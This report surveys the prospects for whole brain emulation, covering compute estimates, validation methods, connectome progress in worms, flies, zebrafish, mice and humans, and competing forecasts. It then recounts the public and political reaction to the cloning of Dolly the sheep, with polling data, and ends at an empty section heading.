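Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing needs of a moderately detailed human brain model, with five compartments per neuron and synapses that have short-term plasticity but no lasting kind. Such a model takes 10,000 steps for each second of brain time. If there are 170 trillion synapses and each needs about 8 operations per step, the synapses alone require

*1.7×10^14 × 8 × 10^4 ≈ 1.4×10^19* operations a second.

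The neurons add only about 2%. An H100, a widely used AI processor from Nvidia, can do about 6.7×10^13 general-purpose operations a second. At that rate, a brain running at normal speed would need about 209,000 H100s.

The largest AI data centres have roughly this many processors. But the calculation assumes that each one is always busy, and in practice they would spend most of their time waiting for data. If each synapse needs 16 bytes of memory, the whole brain needs 2.7 petabytes, which would fill the memory of about 34,000 H100s. If the model updates every synapse at every step, it must read all of that data 10,000 times a second. An H100 reads about 3 terabytes a second from its memory, so this would take about nine million of them, more than forty times as many as the arithmetic requires.

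Engineers call this the memory wall, and it is getting worse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the peak arithmetic speed of hardware has tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by a factor of 1.4. At those rates, arithmetic becomes about 240 times faster over ten years, memory 10 times and links 5 times.

The obvious remedy is to update a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If a neuron fires once a second, its synapses need no update in 9,999 of the 10,000 steps. When the next spike arrives, the computer can calculate how far their values have decayed. This greatly reduces both arithmetic and memory traffic. It doesn't reduce the 2.7 petabytes, because the computer must still store the values of idle synapses, and spikes must still travel between thousands of processors on time. Lasting plasticity would require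 storing more numbers per synapse.

All these figures depend on how much detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain ran from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second. Emulating a mouse brain with simple neuron models needs about 10^14 operations a second, which one modern processor can manage, and one or two terabytes of memory, which must be spread across several. Schons puts the total at about 20 processors. Computing power is therefore unlikely to delay mouse emulation.

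### The Fudan run

The largest test so far took place at Fudan University in Shanghai. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 processors. When the model neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, each second of brain time took 65 seconds to simulate. At 30 times a second, it took 118.8 seconds. At the slower speed, the five minutes of brain time that Schons describes would have taken about ten hours.

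In *Digital Twin Brain*, a companion paper on the same platform, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) report that memory access and communication limited the simulation more than arithmetic did. They wrote software to place heavily connected neurons on the same processor, which cut the heaviest traffic between processors by up to half.

The simulation was a remarkable feat of computing, but it was not an emulation. Its wiring was based on coarse MRI scans of the brain of Jianfeng Feng, who led the work. In the cortex, each three-millimetre cube of the scans represented an average of 834,000 neurons. The scans provided estimates of how strongly the cubes were connected, but not in which direction. Software joined individual neurons largely at random to fit those estimates. Each neuron had an average of about 560 synapses, far fewer than real neurons have, and none of the synapses could change through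 learning.

The team compared the model with Feng's brain using the blood-flow signals that an MRI scanner had recorded while he rested. They adjusted the model's synapses until its signals matched his with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. This was not an independent test, because they had tuned the model to the same signals. They also did the tuning on a version with only 200 million neurons, and found that larger versions gave nearly the same result. If a model with 0.2% of the neurons can produce the same signals, then matching them is very little evidence that the neurons are right.

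In a second, more demanding comparison, one of the team looked at pictures in the scanner and rated how pleasant they were. The researchers fed the model an input reconstructed from activity in the visual part of that person's brain, and let it spread. The correlation between the model's activity and the person's averaged 0.53 across the brain, but was only 0.35 in the brainstem. The researchers also used the model's activity to predict the ratings of 30 pictures, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with the real ratings. So the coarse wiring carried some information about how signals travel between regions. That is useful for studying regions, but the model is still a simulation, because its neurons don't correspond to particular neurons in anyone's head.

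### How to tell whether an emulation works

The most natural way to test a candidate emulation is to give it a virtual body and see whether it behaves like the scanned animal. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues have proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver, for instance, would have to build a dam as a real one does. The original Turing test checks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation.

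But the virtual body or other software may produce the behaviour, as the Carboncopies Foundation warned. In September 2026, after the release of a new fly connectome, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault examined those whose code he could find. The creator of one fly, which played the rhythm game Beat Saber, said it had trained too heavily on a single music track and could not play others. Other projects added a flexible AI program to the connectome, and that program could have learned the task without it.

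A stricter test compares the model's neural activity with the animal's. ZAPBench, a benchmark built on recordings from a larval zebrafish, gives a model 10 seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons and scores how well it predicts the next 30 seconds. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard is that errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. To apply it, researchers can measure how much the fish's activity varies when it meets the same situation twice.

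Accurate predictions are not enough to show that a model is an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a neural network that learned from 900 minutes of recordings to predict how cells in a mouse's visual cortex would respond to new films. It was a very good simulation, but it contained no map of the mouse's wiring, and a test of prediction alone could not have distinguished it from an emulation.

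To tell them apart, experimenters silence or stimulate a neuron in the living animal, do the same to its counterpart in the model, and compare the effects. A model that has only learned the usual patterns of activity will tend to fail when an intervention disrupts those patterns. Shiu and colleagues ran this kind of test on a small scale by switching neurons on and off in real flies. The result counts only if the modellers did not use the same experiments to tune the model.

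Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a set of tests covering activity, behaviour and interference, because each can miss what another detects. The set should also include a test of learning. The laboratory could train the animal and the model on the same task for several days and compare the mistakes they make as they learn.

In a mouse, experimenters could test only a small sample of neurons this way. Ideally they would choose the sample after the modellers had committed to their predictions. They would then have to trust that the model was about as accurate for the rest of the brain.

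## How near is the emulation of a fly, a mouse or a human?

As of December 2026, biologists have completed wiring maps of the roundworm and the fruit fly and drafted one for a young zebrafish. They have mapped only tiny samples of mouse and human brain tissue.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most advanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete, for ten worms | Crawls in a virtual body but can't learn |
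| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain, 166,000 with the nerve cord | Complete, for both sexes | Most of the brain as point neurons, tested on two reflexes |
| Larval zebrafish | About 140,000 | Draft, still in proofreading | Basic whole-brain models |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1/500 of the brain, mostly not proofread | 230,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain | The Fudan simulation, with wiring estimated from MRI |

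### The worm

The nematode worm seems the obvious place to start, and scientists have been trying to simulate it for more than 25 years, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*. The most advanced attempt, BAAIWorm, connects a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated body and reproduces basic crawling. The simulation can't learn because its synapses never change, and it doesn't copy any particular worm.

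Researchers disagree about whether to finish emulating the worm before moving on to other animals. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) argues for starting with the worm. It proposes mapping the worm's molecules, wiring and activity together, learning how the molecules determine what each neuron does, and then scaling the methods up to zebrafish, mice and people. Deng, at the McGovern Institute, also favours the worm. Schons thinks the first success will most likely be a zebrafish, because a larval fish is much easier to record from than a crawling worm.

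Schons also points out that methods often fail to transfer from one species to another. Researchers lack the genetic tools to make some animals' neurons glow, some animals can't tolerate being held still under a microscope, and others have neurons too deep for light to reach. Fly neurons are much finer than mouse neurons, so imaging them requires higher resolution. If he is right, an emulated worm would show that emulation is possible, but it would save less work on the mouse than its supporters hope.

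### The fly

The fly has the best wiring maps of any animal with a complex brain. FlyWire, a project led from Princeton, published a map of a female fly's brain in October 2024, with 139,255 proofread neurons. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, maps a male fly's entire central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain call it the largest brain map so far. Most of the extra neurons belong to the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord, which the FlyWire map did not include.

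The nerve cord matters for emulation because the brain controls the legs and wings through it. "It basically lets us get from eyes to legs in one go," Greg Jefferis, one of the project's leaders, said in Janelia's announcement. A second complete map also lets researchers see which connections vary between individuals, so they can keep one fly's quirks out of a generic emulation.

The virtual fly that Eon Systems showed in March 2026 had no nerve cord. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company joined the Berkeley brain model to an existing virtual body, with the two exchanging signals every 15 milliseconds. More than a thousand neurons carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, but Eon used only a few of them, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each would affect turning or speed. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moved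 the legs. Eon calls the activity of the fly's visual system "decorative" because it hardly affected what the fly did.

The brain model still can't learn, as Eon admits, and has changed little since Shiu and colleagues published it in 2024. Eon also says the result doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's whole range of behaviour.

The walking of Eon's virtual fly proved little. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, other researchers reported that a neural network based on a worm's wiring could also operate a virtual fly's body (*The Transmitter's ‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*).

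A laboratory could plausibly meet the standard for a minimal brain emulation of a fly within a year or two. The Berkeley model covers about 91% of the neurons that FlyWire has now proofread, a little short of the 95% required, and it still needs more cell types. Both can be added without a new scan. Showing that the model is accurate would take longer, because nobody has recorded the activity of most of a fly's brain and then mapped the wiring of the same fly.

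### The zebrafish

Such a dataset is nearly ready for a zebrafish. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes the dataset, which grew out of the recording behind ZAPBench. Researchers recorded the neural activity of a six-day-old fish while it performed a range of behaviours, and have since matched that activity, cell by cell, to a scan of its brain. The scan also covers sense organs and the nerves that drive the muscles, so researchers can follow a signal from sensation to movement.

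The connectome has appeared only as a draft. Janelia planned to release a fairly complete version at the end of July 2026. Proofreaders are spending about 35 person-years on the whole connectome, nearly as many as the fly brain took. Schons had expected the full connectome in 2026, but in September Januszewski and Jain still described the fully proofread map as upcoming. Outside laboratories can use the draft if they agree not to submit papers based on it before December 2027, so published fish models that use both the wiring and the activity are likely to be scarce before 2028.

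The data also have gaps. The draft map has about 140,000 neurons, while the recording covers about 70,000. Google and Harvard are preparing a map of another larval fish that adds the molecular types of its cells. Modellers will have to combine data from several fish to fill in what is missing from each.

Researchers have also made some progress on learning. In September 2026 a team led by Columbia University published a map of the wiring in part of the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish, which senses its surroundings with electric fields. The team combined the map with other data to produce what Januszewski and Jain consider the most complete mechanistic model of learning in any vertebrate brain. The model covers only one circuit, but it suggests that researchers can work out at least some learning rules from a static map if they already know a lot about what the circuit does.

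### The mouse and the human

The best-known sample of mouse brain is the cubic millimetre of visual cortex from MICrONS, a programme funded by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. A whole mouse brain is 500 times larger. The US National Institutes of Health began a bigger programme in 2023. According to Schons, it aims to scan about 17 cubic millimetres, or about a thirtieth of a mouse brain, by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete wiring map by 2033.

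Other estimates for the complete map vary widely. The McGovern Institute estimates 10 to 15 years. Schons thinks a $100 million project could produce one in about five years, using expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and automated proofreading. His estimate assumes that all three methods work at full scale, which nobody has yet shown.

Models of the mouse brain are also small. The Allen Institute mentions one with 230,000 neurons of the visual cortex, about 0.3% of the mouse's total. Such a model is useful for studying how the cortex processes images, but it can't control a mouse's body because it lacks the brainstem, the cerebellum and nearly all the rest of the brain.

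The largest piece of human cortex mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, out of 1.2 million in the whole brain. Other human projects work at a much coarser scale. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports on the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which private donors are funding. The team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it. That is about 140 hours per person, far more than most imaging studies gather. But the scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields, which reflect the combined activity of many thousands of neurons, so even a model that predicted those signals well would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

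### What the forecasts assume

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if models of neurons' electrical behaviour turned out to be detailed enough. They expected emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. In 2014 Sandberg made a more formal estimate by running a model many times with random assumptions about computing, scanning and neuroscience. Among the runs in which emulation arrived, the median date was 2059, and the middle half of the dates fell between 2047 and 2074.

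The most detailed recent forecast comes from Schons. He thinks researchers could build an accurate, well-tested emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval fish's, between about 2029 and 2034. He expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, at a cost of about a billion dollars, and the first human one by the late 2040s, at tens of billions. These dates are very close to those in the 2008 roadmap. The field has advanced a great deal since then, at roughly the pace the roadmap required.

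Schons calls his mouse and human dates optimistic. He assumes that the small-brain emulations succeed and, for the mouse, that software can infer the activity nobody can record. By his estimate, costs could be ten times higher, the mouse emulation could take ten years longer, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. His human forecast therefore runs from the late 2040s to nearly 2100.

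An Allen Institute article also gives three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish and a few decades for a human. It is not independent support, because it reports on the study that Schons led, which an Allen Institute researcher helped to write.

Neuroscientists in general expect whole brain emulation to take much longer. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. Thirty-three had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 had presented work at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. For worms, mice and humans separately, respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that a whole brain emulation of at least one individual would exist. The median answers appear below, next to Schons's dates.

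| Forecast | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons, central estimate | 2029–2034 (fly or fish) | 2030s | Late 2040s |
| Survey, 10% confident | 2035 (worm) | 2045 | 2075 |
| Survey, 50% confident | 2045 (worm) | 2065 | 2125 |
| Survey, 90% confident | 2055 (worm) | 2095 | 2200 |

Schons's central date for a mouse emulation is earlier than the year in which the typical survey respondent saw even a 10% chance of one. His date for a human emulation is more than 25 years earlier than the respondents' equivalent year. Some of the gap may come from different definitions. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain whose responses are "indistinguishable from the biological version on which it was based", which sounds like a copy of a particular individual's brain. Schons is forecasting generic emulations, which are easier.

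The questions also rest on different assumptions. Schons estimates how soon emulation could arrive if it were funded and each stage worked, whereas the respondents had to allow for the possibility that nobody would fund it. A person could reasonably agree with Schons about the technology and still expect the emulation of a mouse decades later than he does.

The survey has weaknesses too. Only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the conference group replied, and just 230 people answered every compulsory question. Respondents chose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so a median of 2125 could represent any year from about 2110 to 2137. The questionnaire took 20 minutes, whereas Schons and his colleagues spent more than 3,500 hours on the subject. But working neuroscientists may know better than anyone how often promising methods fail.

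Only about one in ten respondents gave human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever happening. They were less sure how it could be done. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that an emulation made from a perfectly preserved brain could reproduce the original animal's long-term memories if the only activity recordings came from other members of the species, and a 62% chance with recordings from the same animal's brain cells. The lower figure is more relevant for a mouse or a person, because complete recordings from the same brain will not be available.

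### Who gains from an early date

The earliest date for a mouse comes from the company Eon, which plans to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March 2026. Gizmodo's *Could This AI Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading* called the timeline ambitious "to put it mildly", noting that researchers had needed nine years to map part of the mouse visual system. Untapped Ventures repeats the two-year goal in the announcement of its investment in Eon, but both firms benefit if other investors believe it.

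To image a mouse brain in two years, Eon would need about 40 of the fastest electron microscopes running from the first day. With expansion microscopy, which Untapped says Eon uses, it would need about 185 microscopes running at the speed of Google's demonstration, though faster optics would reduce the number. Either way, imaging would take the full two years, leaving no time to trace the neurons or test the model.

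Eon could still present a model by 2028. Computing power would not be an obstacle, and modellers could fill in the wiring with statistical averages from existing samples. The model might have the right number of neurons and a convincing body, but without an accurate connectome it would be a simulation rather than an emulation by the standard of Zanichelli and colleagues.

Others have milder interests. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, now at Eon, hope their report will attract new people to the field. Kendziorra, who co-wrote the survey, works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which promotes preserving people after death, and his co-author Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book arguing that brain preservation could help to abolish death. Early dates would suit them both, but their survey produced late ones, and they told invitees only that it was about the neuroscience of memory.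 Their views therefore probably didn't bias the forecasts much.

### What AI could speed up

AI already traces neurons and has begun to take over the proofreading. More capable AI will probably make these and other computational steps, such as fitting models to recordings, much cheaper.

The rest of the work happens in a laboratory. AI could design better stains and run robots that handle samples day and night, but chemicals still need time to soak through a brain. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a shortage of good experimental data is the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

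Imaging limits how much AI could speed up mapping the mouse connectome. Wellcome estimates that the project would take 17 years, including about five for imaging. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would go only about 3.4 times faster. Buying more microscopes would shorten the imaging, but it would require more money.

Schons therefore doubts that AI will greatly shorten the schedule. He expects "extraordinary acceleration in some places" but doesn't think the gains will multiply across dozens of steps, each of which has to wait for the one before and can fail in its own way. Much of the skill is also tacit, learned over years at the bench. His argument is persuasive for AI that only helps human researchers, but less clearly so for AI that could plan the whole programme, run it through robots, and learn from thousands of experiments at once.

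An AI far better than any human scientist, with ten billion dollars to emulate a human brain, would write nearly perfect software, so the remaining delays would be physical. It would first need to find the rules for how neurons change during learning. It could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in many different patterns, and preserve them at set times to see what had changed. It could run a million dishes at once, but the neurons would still take months to mature. It could try to simulate the molecules instead. Simulation currently costs at least a thousand times more per measurement than the experiment, although better algorithms might eliminate the difference.

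The next step would have to be practice on mice. Each round would mean scanning a brain, building a model and comparing it with living animals, and two months per round would be fast. Several rounds might be necessary, because a missing molecule could go unnoticed until the model behaved differently from the animals. Some of the tests can't be sped up. For example, checking whether the emulation forgets a maze at the right rate over a month takes a month, because a real mouse has to be observed for that long.

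Scanning a human brain would make sense only after that, since a mistake would destroy the brain and waste the scan. Chemical preparation would take at least several weeks. Imaging the brain in a year would take around 16,000 expansion microscopes, with faster optics than anyone has combined with expansion microscopy, and one or two thousand people or robots to handle the tissue. Finishing in three months would take four times as many microscopes. In either case, someone would have to manufacture the microscopes first.

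If every step worked the first time, the programme might take about six months. A year or more is a safer guess, and a cautious project would probably add monkeys between the mice and the human, which would take longer still. The argument's least certain assumption is that no better scanning method exists. But any method would have to collect petabytes of detail spread through more than a litre of tissue, and known methods for living brains are far too coarse or can't reach deep enough.

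This argument suggests that a human emulation probably won't come before such an AI, and it limits how suddenly one could follow, but it is no reason to expect a long wait. A year or two is short compared with the decades in the forecasts. If AI of this kind exists in the 2030s and somebody pays for the microscopes, the survey's median of 2125 could be too late by most of a century.

AI might also reduce the demand for emulation. Schons first took an interest in emulation because he hoped AI built from human brains would share human values, but he is now less certain of this because AI is developing so quickly. If ordinary AI can already test drugs or do the work people had imagined for emulated minds, investors will have less reason to spend tens of billions on emulating a brain. Medical research and the wish to escape death would still be reasons to do it, and might be enough to sustain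 demand.

### Which demonstration could come first

The first emulation to meet the minimal standard will probably be of a fly or a larval zebrafish. The fly could meet it sooner because its wiring map is finished. But the fish is the better candidate for the first emulation that researchers can show to be accurate, since its wiring and activity data come from the same animal. If Schons is right, that will happen by about 2034. The worm could overtake both if someone learned to record its neurons properly, but its small size hasn't helped much so far.

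Partial results for the mouse are likely to come before a real emulation. The NIH programme may have mapped the wiring of a thirtieth of the brain by around 2028, and modellers will use it to build larger pieces of cortex. A whole-brain model with some measured wiring and a lot of guesswork could follow at almost any time. A real emulation in the 2030s would require a funder to commit about a billion dollars soon, and the methods for inferring activity would have to work in mammals. The 2040s or 2050s seem more likely unless AI speeds up the laboratory work as well as the software.

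A human emulation should come later than a mouse emulation, because a human brain is more than a thousand times larger than a mouse's and nobody is likely to risk a human scan before the method has worked in a mouse. The Stanford project could well announce a "digital twin" of a human brain in the early 2030s, long before a human emulation exists, and some readers may mistake it for one.

Schons expects the first emulations to be generic. The zebrafish might be a partial exception, because a model built from the Fish Fire&Wire data would have the wiring and recorded habits of one fish, though that fish was only six days old when it died and had presumably learned very little. Nobody will have a recording like that for a whole mouse. The first emulated mouse will therefore most likely be generic, combining the wiring of one animal with the activity of others, and it will have no past that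 anyone could check.

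## What happened after Dolly the sheep was announced?

Forecasts of when an emulated mouse might appear don't cover how the public would react. The closest precedent is the reaction to Dolly. Biologists had been cloning animals for more than 40 years before her, mostly with little public attention. Yet within three weeks of the first big newspaper story about her, the US president had banned federal funding for human cloning and the European Parliament had called for a worldwide ban on the practice.

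### One lamb from 277 eggs

To clone an animal, biologists remove the genetic material from an egg, replace it with material from the animal they want to copy, and grow the embryo in a surrogate mother. By the mid-1980s several groups had cloned sheep and cattle this way, but only from early embryos. Harry Griffin was assistant director of the Roslin Institute, the farm-animal research centre near Edinburgh where Dolly was born. In *Dolly*, he recalls that most scientists thought a specialised cell could never return to the start of development.

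Ian Wilmut's team at Roslin, working with the company PPL Therapeutics, showed that it could. They took cells from the udder of a six-year-old ewe and starved them until they stopped dividing. Then they used an electric pulse to fuse each cell with an egg whose nucleus had been removed. Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997) report in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* that 277 fused eggs yielded 29 embryos good enough to implant. One of the 13 ewes that received them became pregnant and gave birth to Dolly on 5 July 1996.

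Popular accounts often mention 276 failed attempts. That is the number of eggs that failed, most of which never grew into a usable embryo, not the number of dead or deformed lambs. But across the whole experiment, which also cloned sheep from embryo and foetal cells, the team lost 62% of the foetuses, compared with about 6% after natural mating. One lamb died within minutes of birth.

The paper doesn't mention human beings. The uses it suggests are in farming and biotechnology, such as copying the best livestock.

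### How the news got out

Roslin and PPL kept Dolly secret for seven months. PPL said it had to check that she was a true genetic copy and wanted the credibility of publishing in *Nature* (Hamilton, 1997, *Dolly does battle with the wolves*). Reporters noticed that Wilmut had held back the announcement until he had registered a patent, another possible reason for the delay (Nelkin and Lindee, 2001, *Cloning in the Popular Imagination*).

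The scientists expected a fuss. They hired a public relations firm, Wilmut took lessons in giving television interviews, and a documentary crew was already filming at Roslin. These details come from *Dolly, Dr. Seed, and Five Issues that Need Study*, a 1998 talk in which Hotz, a *Los Angeles Times* reporter, reconstructed the events for other science writers.

*Nature* planned to publish the Dolly paper on Thursday 27 February 1997. The Friday before, it sent journalists an advance notice under an embargo that barred them from publishing their stories until Wednesday evening. An Italian news agency ran the news that same day, and at least three Italian newspapers followed on Saturday. But it was Robin McKie's story in the British newspaper the *Observer*, on Sunday 23 February, that set off the worldwide coverage.

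Hamilton accuses a Sunday newspaper of breaking the embargo. *Nature* later decided that McKie, who didn't normally receive its notices, had done his own reporting with the help of at least one confidential source. If so, the Italian papers broke the embargo, not the *Observer*. The leak probably made little difference, because *Nature* had already told the world's science reporters about Dolly and they would have published a few days later.

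Discussion turned from sheep to people immediately. In the third paragraph of *Scientists clone adult sheep*, McKie (1997) mentioned *Brave New World* and *The Boys from Brazil*, a film about clones of Hitler. He also reported that human cloning would be illegal in Britain and that no responsible biologist would support it. He mistakenly described Dolly as a few weeks old, but he was right that the prospect of cloned people would attract the most attention.

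In the first week, Roslin, PPL and their publicists answered more than 2,000 telephone calls and gave 16 film crews and over 50 photographers access to Dolly. PPL's share price rose by as much as 65%, to 552p, but fell to around 450p by April. Hotz counted more than 15,500 English-language stories about cloning over the next year, including 252 about cloning the basketball player Michael Jordan. Slightly fewer stories mentioned El Niño.

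Hotz complained that remarkably few stories reported that Roslin wanted to use cloning to alter the genes of farm animals so that, for example, sheep would produce human medicines in their milk. Hyde, writing in the *Journal of Communication Inquiry*, found that news reports about cloning were largely speculation about the future, although journalists are supposed to report what has happened.

### From a funding ban to a treaty

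Politicians reacted within days. BioCentury's *Drawing the line at humans* (1997) reports that Senator Kit Bond and two colleagues introduced a bill that week to permanently ban federal funding of human cloning. President Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel he had recently appointed, to report within 90 days.

Without waiting for the report, Clinton banned the use of federal money for cloning human beings on 4 March, nine days after McKie's story, and asked private laboratories to observe a voluntary moratorium. In his *Remarks Announcing the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (1997), he compared the discovery to the splitting of the atom and said that each human life was "born of a miracle that reaches beyond laboratory science". He told a reporter that, as far as he knew, no federal money was going to human cloning, so the ban stopped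 no research.

The European Parliament passed its *Resolution on Cloning* (1997) on 12 March. It declared that human cloning could not "under any circumstances be justified or tolerated by any society", called for a worldwide ban with criminal penalties, and said that everyone has a right to their own genetic identity. Parliament had already opposed cloning human embryos in 1989 and 1993. It also worried that "sensationalist and alarmist information" might deprive society of the benefits of biotechnology. It asked for strict legal controls on animal cloning, but not a ban.

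The Independent reported that the British House of Commons science committee also wanted human cloning outlawed but warned against hindering research on animals. The committee criticised the agriculture ministry for dropping its funding of Wilmut's team.

The American commission reported in June. In *Recommendations of the Commission*, the report's last chapter, its members concluded that trying to create a child by Dolly's method was morally unacceptable "at this time", mainly because the method was unsafe. They recommended a federal ban that would expire unless Congress renewed it, with a review after three to five years. They left open whether cloning should ever be allowed, because they thought people needed more time to discuss its effects on children, families and society. They saw no need for new rules on cloning animals.

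Clinton accepted the advice. On 9 June, in *Remarks Announcing Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation* (1997), he said he was sending Congress a bill to ban human cloning, which lawmakers would review after five years. He added that there was "nothing inherently immoral or wrong with these new techniques" when people used them properly. The same day, according to Nelkin and Lindee, a Swiss-based group launched a company that offered to clone children for wealthy parents for $200,000.

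International bodies went further than the commission, because their bans had no end date. UNESCO's member states unanimously adopted the *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* on 11 November 1997. The declaration, which isn't legally binding, says that countries should not permit practices contrary to human dignity, "such as reproductive cloning of human beings".

On 12 January 1998, less than eleven months after McKie's story, 19 countries signed a treaty against human cloning, the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998). It prohibits "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another", living or dead. It doesn't cover identical twins, which the drafters noted occur naturally. They defined "genetically identical" as having the same set of genes in the cell nucleus, so a brain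 emulation, which has no cells, would fall outside the treaty. The treaty took effect on 1 March 2001. The Dutch government's treaty database lists 24 countries that have ratified it and nine that have only signed. Britain and Germany are on neither list, although both ban human cloning in their own laws.

### Bans prompted by people who had cloned nobody

Several later laws followed announcements by people who said they would clone a human being. Richard Seed, a physicist in Chicago, described such a plan at a conference in December 1997. At least half a dozen science writers heard him, and most ignored him. A month later, National Public Radio broadcast a report on him and sent advance transcripts to newsrooms across the country. Hotz counted 736 major stories about Seed in barely two months, and they revived efforts in Congress to pass a ban. As far as Hotz could tell, only the radio reporter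 had checked that a fertility clinic was prepared to help Seed.

In late 2001 a doctor named Panayiotis Zavos said he would go ahead with human cloning by the end of the year. CORDIS's *Parliament rejects move to ban human cloning* reports that the parliament of Cyprus, his home country, approved a ban 30 minutes after receiving it. Britain rushed through a law against reproductive cloning at about the same time, but still allowed scientists to clone embryos for research under strict controls.

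Canada's 2004 law banned both kinds of cloning. The legal scholar Timothy Caulfield attributes the law partly to Dolly and partly to the Raelians, a religious movement that claimed, without proof, to have produced a cloned baby. Big Think's *Ten Years After Dolly, Neither Cloned Super Models Nor Miracle Medicines* quotes his astonishment that "a cloning hoax could have such a direct impact on Canadian science policy". On 8 March 2005, eight years after the first reports about Dolly, the UN General Assembly approved the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005).

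### What people told pollsters

Most Americans disliked the idea of human cloning from the start. In a February 1997 poll by CNN, *USA Today* and Gallup, 87% said cloning humans would be bad for humanity and 88% said it would be morally wrong, according to Carroll's *Americans Oppose Human Cloning*.

This opposition predated Dolly. In 1993, scientists at George Washington University split a human embryo that could not have survived, and journalists covered the experiment as if it would lead to the mass production of people. Nelkin and Lindee cite a *Time* survey from that year in which 75% said cloning was not a good thing and 58% called it morally wrong. Dolly may have hardened opinion, although the two polls are not strictly comparable.

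Gallup has asked Americans almost every year since 2001 whether cloning humans is morally acceptable or wrong, and has asked the same about cloning animals. Gallup's *Cloning* contains the full series.

| Year | Cloning humans: acceptable / wrong | Cloning animals: acceptable / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 7% / 88% | 31% / 63% |
| 2010 | 9% / 88% | 31% / 63% |
| 2018 | 16% / 81% | 40% / 57% |
| 2025 | 8% / 87% | 34% / 59% |
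| 2026 | 9% / 86% | 27% / 64% |

These opinions have hardly changed in 25 years of living with cloned animals. In 2026, 27% accepted animal cloning, the lowest share on record. But Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that approval of birth control and gambling also fell to record lows in the same poll, so the latest drop may have little to do with cloning.

More surprisingly, approval of both kinds of cloning peaked in a 2018 Gallup poll, taken four months after Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by a method like Dolly's. Monkeys are much closer to humans than sheep are, yet approval of animal cloning rose to a record 40%, from 32% the year before.

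In May 2001, Americans' views on animal cloning varied with how important religion was to them, but their views on human cloning hardly did. Most of those who said religion was not very important would have allowed animal cloning, compared with 22% of those who called it very important. More than 80% of both groups opposed human cloning.

People were less strict when pollsters asked about laws and research. These answers come from the years after Dolly:

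- In a 1998 poll by the firm Penn, Schoen and Berland, only a slight majority wanted the government to ban human cloning forever. Another 27% preferred to wait and see, and 16% would have let research continue.
- In June 1999, 58% told NBC and the *Wall Street Journal* that they favoured an outright ban on cloning human beings. When the same pollsters asked in mid-1999 about banning "medical research" on human cloning, 47% were in favour and 48% against.
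- In November 2001, 54% supported cloning that was "not designed to specifically result in the birth of a human being" but might help to treat diseases, as Jones and Carroll (2001) report in *Americans Oppose Idea of Human Cloning*. In the same poll, 88% opposed cloning meant to produce a baby.
- In January 2003, 59% told Gallup that human cloning should be banned, while 34% would have allowed it for research.

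Mentioning medicine in some of these questions probably raised support. Even so, the polls suggest that most people could not accept a cloned baby but were much more divided about the science.

The public's reasons for opposing human cloning also differed from the commission's. In a *Time* and CNN poll of February 2001, about a third of those who thought human cloning a bad idea gave religious reasons. Another 22% said it interfered with individuality, 22% said people could use it for questionable purposes, and only 14% said the technology was dangerous. The commission had objected mainly that cloning was dangerous. If cloning became safe, that objection would disappear, but most opponents would probably still object. Their opposition was closer to a Frankenstein reaction than to ordinary worry about risk.

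It is harder to know how strongly people felt. Griffin noticed that Roslin received very few letters from the public, despite many calls from journalists. He concluded that most people were calm about it and enjoyed the stories much as they enjoyed *The X-Files*. He had an obvious interest in thinking so, but he has a point, since people can tell a pollster that something is wrong and never think about it again.

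### What the press did with Dolly

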